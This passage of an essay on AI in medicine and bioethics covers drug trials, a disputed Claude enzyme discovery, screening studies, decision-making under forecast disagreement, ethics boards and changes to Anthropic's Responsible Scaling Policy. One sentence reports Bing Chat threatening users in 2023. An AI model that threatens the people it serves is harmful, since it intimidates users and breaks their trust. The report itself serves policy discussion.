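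He is more optimistic about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this view. Suppose half the patients with a disease die within a year. Under the usual assumptions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a drug that cuts the death rate to 45%. If the drug cuts it to 10%, they need only about 20 in each group. But a trial that small would almost certainly miss a side effect that kills one patient in a thousand. Researchers would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such death.

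Some trials are also slow because the disease develops slowly. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. During a pandemic, though, many volunteers are exposed to the virus within weeks, so researchers soon learn whether a vaccine works. They can't learn as quickly whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75. Amodei hopes that AI will provide better cell and animal models, which would predict what a drug does in people. Regulators would first have to check those predictions against some of the slow trials that the models are meant to replace.

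Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, says a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Suppose one takes 12 years, with five spent finding the molecule and testing it in the laboratory and seven on trials and approval. If AI made the first part instantaneous, patients would still wait seven years. Amodei envisions a very effective drug taking about a year from start to finish, which would require shorter trials as well.

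### A disputed discovery

AI is already shortening the search for promising leads, though people disagree about how much of the work it does alone. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 such enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside an enzyme's gene in a virus that infects bacteria.

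Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that researchers had already identified the enzyme in a viral genome published in 2021, but that, according to Anthropic's scientists, they hadn't described the repeats or a partner gene next to them. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had studied these systems for four years and found the repeats more than a year before the announcement. He hadn't published the work, but he had shared drafts of it with Claude. Another scientist told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about the systems. Anthropic may well have been the first to publish the repeats, but someone else had probably seen them earlier.

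Mestre's more serious charge is that Claude might have learned about the systems from him. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Mestre accepts that he can't prove the charge. According to CNN reporting carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he now finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

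*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* contains some evidence for Claude's ability. The scientists gave the DNA to seven Claude models, and Infobae reports that the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the sequence was in the prompt. When the models had to use analysis tools to find it in files, one of them succeeded in only 32% of attempts. The test shows that Claude can recognise the pattern when given the right sequence, but not how the agents picked this enzyme out of 200,000 so quickly, which is the step Mestre doubts. Outsiders would need the exact prompts to judge that, and The Irish Times says the scientists didn't describe them.

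Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but also predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The finding fits his argument in one way, since a useful clue may have been available in a published genome for five years. But CRISPR, which also began as an odd set of repeats, took decades to become a treatment. Human scientists still carry out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, so Claude is not yet the virtual biologist Amodei described.

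### From molecule to medicine

Once researchers have a promising lead, they have to turn it into something they can test. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. CAS, the scientific information division of the American Chemical Society, reports that a mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus the design was based on. It also says the main obstacle to using them as medicines is now building the viruses and finding out which ones work, more than computing, because scientists must build and screen far more designs for longer genomes. Robots might help, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

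The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a phase 2a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was an early one, meant mainly to test safety, and the groups were very small. Insilico had announced the molecule in early 2021, about four years before these results were published.

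Early signs of benefit often disappear. Recursion, another company that finds drugs with AI, tested REC-994 in a phase 2 trial of 62 people with a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans suggested an improvement, but longer follow-up didn't confirm it, and the company dropped the drug in 2025. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib has gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large tests that usually come before approval. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether AI designed it depends partly on what counts as AI.

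AI can also reduce paperwork. Buntz reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time it takes to write up a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if that is accurate, ten weeks is only about 2% of the time it takes to develop a drug over ten years.

### AI in the clinic

Sparrow and Hatherley (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, see enormous potential for AI in research and as a diagnostic aid. The evidence is stronger for diagnosis than for drugs, because researchers can test software on patients doctors are already examining.

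MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, AI software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without the software. Kristina Lång and her colleagues reported that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

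Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, since some tumours would never have harmed them. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore compared the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. The trial hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. It also tested one product in one country, so the hospital board in the earlier example would still need to check its own software on its own patients.

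Doctors can lose skill by relying on AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed *without* the software, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, and other things may have changed, such as the doctors' workload. It still gives hospitals that use AI to read scans a good reason to have their radiologists read some unaided and to track how well they do.

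Neither the Swedish nor the Polish result amounts to radical change. Clinicians in both countries still decided what to do, and nobody has shown a large gain in healthy life.

### Is AI an exception in bioethics?

Bioethicists disagree about whether AI needs an ethics of its own. Michael Strange, of Malmö University, sorts the hype about AI in health care into three types, which cover both utopian and dystopian stories. He thinks hype distracts policymakers, clinicians and researchers from the many other things that will determine how much good AI does. MASAI is a fair example, because Sweden already had a screening programme that invited women regularly, and without it the software would have had few scans to read.

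Hype may be less common in the research than its critics fear. *Health AI Ethics*, a Bioethics Today review of a book by S. Scott Graham, describes AI tools that Graham built to detect exaggerated claims in scientific abstracts. The tools detected less hype than one might expect, but meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, may be more likely to overstate the benefits. This is a problem for busy hospital boards, which would sensibly read a meta-analysis first.

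Other writers object to treating AI as exceptional at all, a concern reflected in the title of *The Perils of AI over-Exceptionalism in Healthcare* (2025), in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism*, which discusses AI in general, argues that AI magnifies existing processes rather than breaking with the past, and that talk of radical novelty serves particular economic and political interests. In medicine the objection is also practical, because hospitals already have rules for testing devices, reporting injuries and deciding who is liable. A board that thinks AI is unprecedented may spend much longer writing new principles than it would have needed to apply those rules.

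Wolpe takes the opposite view in *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*. He argues that bioethics usually deals with episodes in people's lives, such as a transplant or a decision about dying, and that cloning and genetic engineering have directly affected very few people. AI, by contrast, could be part of nearly everything a patient does. Bioethics Today's *Informed Consent in the Age of Clinical AI* describes AI as shaping notes and judgements inside hospitals, often invisibly and with little disclosure.

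Wolpe is right that a technology people use all day raises questions that a transplant doesn't. But bioethicists also study vaccination and public health, which affect whole populations, so the difference may be one of degree. Wolpe's point also doesn't depend on the presumption that AI will transform society radically. AI could be used throughout medicine and improve it only slightly, or it could design a few extraordinary drugs that patients take without using AI themselves.

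### Duties if the strongest claim is true

The duty to get a patient's consent would change little. Patients would still need to know what a treatment will probably do, what the alternatives are, and that they can refuse. If new treatments arrived ten times as often, doctors would also have to say how long each one had been in use. Lorenzini (2024) concludes from a study of physicians that people should talk about medical AI in terms of its present capabilities and limitations. That is good advice for a conversation with a patient, but a health ministry planning for 2040 has to look further ahead.

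A more immediate problem is that clinicians now use AI for so many tasks that asking patients' permission for each would exhaust everybody. *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026) mentions agents that support diagnosis, triage, documentation and scheduling. A hospital could instead tell patients when AI has influenced a decision about their care and let them ask a clinician to review it. It has reason to do this even if Amodei is completely wrong.

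The duty to have evidence before using a treatment would remain, but researchers might meet it differently. Delay would do more harm. If a cure existed for a disease that killed 10,000 people a month, waiting a year would mean 120,000 deaths. Regulators could reasonably accept a small trial as proof of a very large benefit, provided they followed thousands of patients afterwards to look for rare harms. They shouldn't drop trials altogether, because if AI sent a hundred drugs a year into trials instead of ten, and nine out of ten still failed, there would be 90 failures a year to catch instead of nine.

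Of the ethical issues in medicine, fair access would change most. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a patient who can't afford it today loses roughly those few months. In the future he describes, she might lose decades of life. This would make the case for public funding or price limits far stronger, particularly for people like the Mozambican households that Jecker and colleagues worry about. Amodei counts widespread access among the new challenges that success would bring, and his essay has a section on economic development and poverty.

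Some decisions that affect who gets a treatment are made long before the treatment exists. The Irish Times reports that the company ReNegade Therapeutics filed a patent in 2023 on reverse transcriptases, including the ones Mestre had found. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, so if the enzymes prove useful and the patent is valid, its owner could influence until 2043 who gets the resulting treatments.

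## Deciding what to do when experts disagree

Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancer. Their disagreement justifies a biopsy, rather than an operation or sending the patient home, because cancer is possible but far from certain and a small procedure would tell them more.

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers. Presuming radical change because some forecasts are high, or leaving it aside because experts haven't agreed on it, means ignoring some of the forecasters. Unless one group of forecasters is obviously more reliable, a board should give radical change an intermediate probability and look for policies that suit it.

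### Two questions inside one forecast

A forecast of transformation combines an answer about AI with an answer about society:

P(transformation) = P(rapid progress) × P(transformation given rapid progress) + smaller terms

The smaller terms are the same product calculated for moderate and for slow progress. They are usually smaller because less capable AI will usually change society less.

Experts disagree about both factors, but they disagree more about what would follow from rapid progress. The middle half of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a chance of between 6.7% and 20%, so the top of that range is about three times the bottom. Their pooled forecasts for 2050 imply only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4% a year after rapid progress. The chance of 20% growth must be much lower, perhaps 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive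 growth far higher, at even odds, although we can't compare the figures exactly because theirs is for a different condition and a later deadline.

Suppose two advisers both give rapid AI progress a 14% chance. A sceptic who thinks such progress would have a 2% chance of transforming society gets a 0.3% chance of transformation from rapid progress, while someone who thinks it would have a 50% chance gets 7%. The sceptic also has to count slower progress. If she gives moderate progress a 47% chance, and transformation a 1% chance in that case, this adds about 0.5%, more than she got from rapid progress. A board that asks its advisers only for an overall probability won't find out which of these estimates they disagree about.

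### An illustrative decision

The hospital's board has four policies to choose from. It could wait until AI has visibly changed radiology before doing anything new. It could take robust measures, such as testing its software, keeping its contracts short and having radiologists read some scans unaided. It could act as if transformation were certain and close its training posts now. Or it could take the robust measures and also prepare a larger plan, to be triggered by an agreed sign of rapid change.

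The table gives a loss for each policy in each of the three scenarios described earlier. The losses are invented for illustration. They include the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent, scaled so that the worst outcome is 100. The probabilities are the economists' average answers in Karger and colleagues' survey. For now, we assume that rapid progress always transforms medicine and slower progress never does.

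| Policy | Slow (38.6%) | Moderate (47.4%) | Rapid (14%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 23.5 |
| Robust measures | 8 | 8 | 50 | 13.9 |
| Act as if transformation were certain | 40 | 30 | 10 | 31.1 |
| Robust measures plus a trigger | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11.4 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by the probability of its scenario. For waiting, this is 0.386 × 0 + 0.474 × 20 + 0.14 × 100, or about 23.5.

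Acting as if transformation were certain is the worst policy, even worse than waiting, because there is an 86% chance that the hospital will have closed posts it still needs. The trigger policy is best. It does two units worse than robust measures alone if progress is slow or moderate, but 30 units better if progress is rapid.

Closing the posts would make sense only if rapid progress were much more likely. If we raise the probability of rapid progress and keep the ratio of slow to moderate progress the same, closing the posts beats robust measures only when that probability is above about 40%, and beats the trigger policy only when it is above about 71%. A board that closes its posts is therefore acting as if rapid progress were quite likely, even if it doesn't state a probability.

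The trigger might fail, however, because the sign might not appear in time or the board might see it and do nothing. Suppose a failed trigger raises the loss in the rapid scenario from 20 units to 52, made up of the 50 units lost under robust measures alone and two for the plan. The trigger policy then does worse than robust measures alone if the trigger fails more than about 55% of the time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives reasons to expect some policy triggers to fail. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to remain difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. Governments also need years to set up retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to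 job, so even a trigger that works as intended could come too late if these don't already exist.

Suppose only half the cases of rapid progress would transform medicine. The chance of transformation falls to 7%, and we count the other 7% as moderate. The expected losses become 17.9 for waiting, 10.9 for robust measures, 32.5 for acting as if transformation were certain, and 10.7 for the trigger policy. The order is the same, but robust measures now beat waiting by 6.9 units instead of 9.6. The trigger policy beats robust measures by only 0.2 units instead of 2.5, and loses that lead if the trigger fails more than about 11% of the time. If the chance of transformation is below about 6%, even a perfect trigger isn't worth having, because the board will probably never need the plan.

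The result also depends on the invented losses. If robust measures left a loss of 30 in the rapid scenario instead of 50, they would beat the trigger policy even at the original 14%. Someone who gave slow progress an 80% chance, moderate progress 18% and rapid progress 2% would do best to wait. So the example is a strong argument against acting as if transformation were certain, but a much weaker one for choosing the trigger policy over robust measures.

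### When the probabilities are vague

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding for the same reason they decline to give probabilities for AI risk. They point out that there are no similar past events, that we have no model of the risks as precise as the one poker players have of their game, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know that the risk of extinction is 3% and not 0.3%. It is weaker against the hospital's board, which can look at how quickly hospitals adopted earlier technologies. The board also doesn't need a precise figure. On the original assumptions, the trigger policy is best for any chance of rapid progress between about 6% and 71%. If the board can say only that the chance is between 1% and 20%, the comparison still slightly favours the trigger policy, which could turn out up to 1.7 units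 worse than robust measures, while robust measures could turn out up to 4.4 units worse than the trigger policy.

Climate economists have long had a similar problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the possibilities. The usual response is to vary the model, the scenario or an uncertain number and check whether the conclusion still holds. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends a more elaborate version for AI called Robust Decision Making, in which planners test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. The paper warns that people who rely on contested forecasts tend either to deadlock over their assumptions or to make plans that fail when the future turns out differently. A hospital's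 board could do something similar on a small scale by having each member fill in the table separately, then looking for a policy that does reasonably well under every member's answers.

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Some philosophers think peers who discover they disagree should each move towards the other's view. Others think whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion. AI forecasting seems to involve disagreements between peers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

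The hospital's board can usually ignore this question. If rapid progress always transforms medicine, a member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% and one who puts it at 20% should both choose the trigger policy. The question matters if they agree that only half the rapid cases would be transformative, because their estimates of the chance of transformation then fall to about 3% and 10%. The first member should now prefer robust measures and the second the trigger policy. If they split the difference, the trigger policy is better by about a tenth of a unit, which is too little to justify a long debate.

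Economists and computer scientists each have evidence that the other group lacks, so they aren't really peers. The board could ask computer scientists how likely rapid progress is, ask economists how likely such progress would be to transform society radically, and multiply the two probabilities. This is better than averaging their overall forecasts, provided that the economists understand what the machines could do.

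### Very small chances of enormous losses

Suppose a member of the board adds a one-in-a-million chance that AI will end civilisation, and counts this as a loss of a billion units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, about 30 times the largest in the table. If the board has to minimise expected losses, it might seem obliged to stop working on radiology and try to prevent this outcome instead.

But the extra 1,000 units make no difference unless one of the policies changes the chance of catastrophe. Closing a few training posts presumably doesn't. The problem is more serious for a government considering licences for powerful AI models. If licences would cut the chance by a tenth, they are worth 100 units, and if they would raise it by a tenth, they do 100 units of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few developers could raise the chance of catastrophe. Many products would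 then depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They may be wrong, but the calculation depends on whether licences raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that.

A government could therefore ask for some evidence that a policy reduces the risk before including the enormous number in its calculation. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because someone might have good evidence for a tiny reduction. Ignoring every probability below some cutoff isn't safe either, because we could then ignore a large risk by dividing it into enough small ones.

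The case for preparing holds even if experts keep disagreeing. A 7% chance of transformation isn't tiny, and neither is a 1% chance. People insure their homes against fires that are less than 1% likely in any given year.

### Other rules for deciding

The board could also use a rule that doesn't require probabilities. It could choose the policy whose worst loss is smallest, a strict form of precaution. Or it could minimise regret, the difference between its loss and what it would have lost under the best policy for the scenario that occurred. If the board waits and progress is rapid, its regret is 90 units, because it loses 100 when it could have lost 10.

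| Policy | Expected loss | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 23.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Robust measures | 13.9 | 40 | 50 |
| Act as if transformation were certain | 31.1 | 40 | 40 |
| Robust measures plus a trigger | 11.4 | 10 | 20 |

The trigger policy is best by all three rules if the trigger works. But if the trigger might fail, the policy's worst loss rises to 52 and its largest regret to 42. A strictly precautionary board would then act as if transformation were certain. A board that minimises its largest regret would rate that option and robust measures equally.

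Both boards would reach the same conclusion whether the chance of rapid progress was 14% or one in a million, which is a strong reason not to rely on either rule alone. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* likewise says that the rule of making the worst case as good as possible is often too conservative.

The choice of rule can matter in practice. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies by their largest regret. The best policy by this rule reaches net-zero emissions in 2050, towards the fast end of the policies considered. The paper suggests that averaging the results of existing climate-economy models may lead people to recommend higher emissions. But minimising average regret gave the same net-zero date.

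People who favour precaution about AI usually argue that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that this argument is persuasive because the mistake is obvious when an unprepared government suffers a disaster, but nobody can count the companies that never started or the research that never happened because of a badly designed rule. Anyone can defend almost any amount of spending on safety by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent. Precaution can also support either side, since closing the training posts is dangerous too.

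Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, one of four approaches to a technology's dangers in a classification they borrow from Marchant and Stevens. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with the dangers in advance, and liability deals with harm afterwards. Resilience combines elements of both, because people prepare now to limit later damage. Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of these preparations as "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Their examples include early warning systems and protecting the free press.

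Calling robust measures "no regret" is a slight exaggeration, because in the table they cost eight units even if progress is slow, when waiting would have cost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a free press is valuable for many other reasons, so its true cost as a precaution against AI is lower. That is fair, but it applies less well to a system for reporting AI incidents. More seriously, robust measures alone leave the hospital with a loss of 50 if progress is rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to be ready to change course, and a trigger would make that advice more specific.

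They argue more convincingly that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A hospital can shorten its software contracts without convincing anyone outside it, but a government that requires licences for AI models has to justify this to people who think the forecast is wrong. The table leaves out this requirement, which seems hard to represent with a number.

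### Waiting for evidence

When a board can't agree on probabilities, waiting for more evidence will help only if somebody produces that evidence in time. If the hospital's board could find out which scenario was coming before it chose a policy, its expected loss would fall from 11.4 to 5.2.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can make the evidence harder to get. Developers decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat started threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For example, developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe them in subtly biased ways. A good record can also be misleading before an unprecedented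 failure. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries made similar demands about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These examples show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but in all of them the danger turned out to be real. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a counterexample, because a health ministry would have been right to ask for more evidence before acting on it.

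The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because such rules would help people learn about the risks.

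They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering the most advanced models with governments, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, only the EU had adopted a requirement to report incidents. If a government makes developers register every model above a certain cost, the main danger is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork.

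That argument is convincing for registration, but less so for independent risk assessments, which could be expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but this doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promise.

They count Narayanan and Kapoor among the people who want strong evidence before governments commit themselves. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including requirements to report harm. The two sides may still disagree about licences, but they agree that governments shouldn't wait passively for evidence.

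Process regulation would also make triggers more reliable, because a hospital or a government can't respond to a sign of rapid change that an AI company has kept secret. When the chance of transformation was 7%, the trigger had to work about 89% of the time to be worth having, so whether the board should have one could depend on better reporting.

### Whose losses, and whose choices

People also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. A patient who wants earlier diagnosis and a trainee who wants a career in radiology could accept the same forecast and still put different losses in the table. Whittlestone and Clarke don't expect ethics research to settle such disputes in time. They draw on work in political science and public health where people who can't agree on a decision try to agree on a fair way to make it, open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. They also cite evidence that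 public participation has led to better decisions about climate policy. The hospital's board could publish its table and invite patients and trainees to challenge the numbers.

The decisions of the AI company's board may change the chance of rapid progress as well as the losses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a forecast of a 20% chance tells decision-makers little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Suppose the company could reduce the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 10% by training its models more slowly, and that progress would otherwise be moderate. With the losses in the table, this would reduce the expected loss by 3.2 units if everyone else was waiting, but by only 0.4 if they had robust measures and a trigger that worked. Slowing down is worth more when the rest of society is less prepared. It is worth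 nothing if a rival takes the company's place, so the board should also consider what its rivals would do.

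## What ethics boards can commit to

An AI company's ethics board may conclude that the company should train its models more slowly, but the company can usually ignore the board. Before a board promises anything about AI, it needs to know what it can make the company do.

### How companies set up their boards

According to Schuett and colleagues, a company that sets up a board has to make five main choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

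The board could advise the company's directors, review models before release, help assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think the decision to release a model is one of the best points to reduce risk. But they warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it.

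Board members who are employees can learn what is going on from colleagues, but senior managers can dismiss them or close the board. An outside board is more independent but depends on the company for much of its information. If the company breaks a contract with the board, a court will usually make it pay compensation rather than do what it promised. Powers that come with a special class of shares are easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds such shares, which let it choose a growing number of the company's directors and eventually a majority.

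Details that look like formalities can matter too. A board that needs a large majority for every decision will often do nothing, and one that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year with its board. Meta funded its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's funding.

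A company's ethics board can consider effects on the whole of society but usually can't stop anything. Research ethics committees at hospitals and universities tend to have more power but a narrower job. They review one proposed study at a time to protect the people who take part, and researchers usually can't begin without their approval. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. So a committee could stop a trial of mammogram software because it endangered the women taking part, but not because hospitals might later train fewer radiologists. Reviewing studies one at a time would also make such a change hard to spot, since no single study would cause it.

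### What happened to three boards

In April 2019, Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council about a week after announcing it. Employees had petitioned the company to remove two members, one of them the president of a right-wing think tank. Google had chosen the members and could close the council as soon as it became embarrassing.

Axon's board did better at first. In 2019 it advised the company not to put facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. But in 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. The board had changed one decision by advising a company that was willing to listen. The resignations may have helped to change another, but members can resign only once. Later that year Axon announced a new council,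 which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Schuett and colleagues also report that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This suggests that a board of insiders can influence a decision if the company involves it early enough, though we don't know what DeepMind would have done without the committee.

None of these boards could force the company to obey. Even Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions are binding, has no say over which AI models Meta builds.

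### Which promises rest on the presumption

A board's promises can be unconditional, conditional on a trigger, or procedural, such as a promise to get outside review. The table gives examples for the hospital's board and the company's board.

| Promise | Kind | Does it rest on the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital tests its mammogram software for bias every year | Unconditional | No |
| The hospital closes its radiology training posts now | Unconditional | Yes |
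| The company supports displaced workers if agents can reliably do most office work | Conditional | No |
| The company stops training if a model passes a danger threshold | Conditional | No |
| The company publishes a risk report twice a year and lets outsiders check it | Procedural | No |

Closing the posts is the only commitment that makes no sense unless radical change is coming. A board can justify a conditional promise if it thinks the trigger is likely enough to be worth planning for. The procedural promise would be useful for today's AI and, like the reporting rules discussed earlier, would make triggers more reliable.

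### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best test so far of a conditional promise by an AI company is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In the original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

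The policy matched safeguards to levels of model ability. For example, if a model might help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add filters for dangerous requests and protect the model better against theft. Anthropic deliberately left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined.

This part of the promise worked. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and it says it has done so when it wasn't sure a model had crossed the threshold. An October 2024 revision required the company to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so missing evidence was a reason for more caution.

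In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits some small lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them. The longer interval may have been sensible, but the company assessed its own lapses and then loosened a rule it had broken.

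Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post that day, saying that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards, since a RAND report had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

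Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives a collective action problem as the central reason. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong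 evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. This follows from its reasoning that a pause by one company would do the least good in such a race. But this is also the most dangerous situation, and probably the one in which people would most want a promise. Uncertainty is also treated differently now. Uncertainty about a model used to require stronger safeguards, but Anthropic now has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack information about them.

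Anthropic added more procedural promises. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead with a model. The directors and the trust must approve the risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

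The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think all such promises are worthless. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. They meant that the company, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, had made sure it couldn't give in to temptation.

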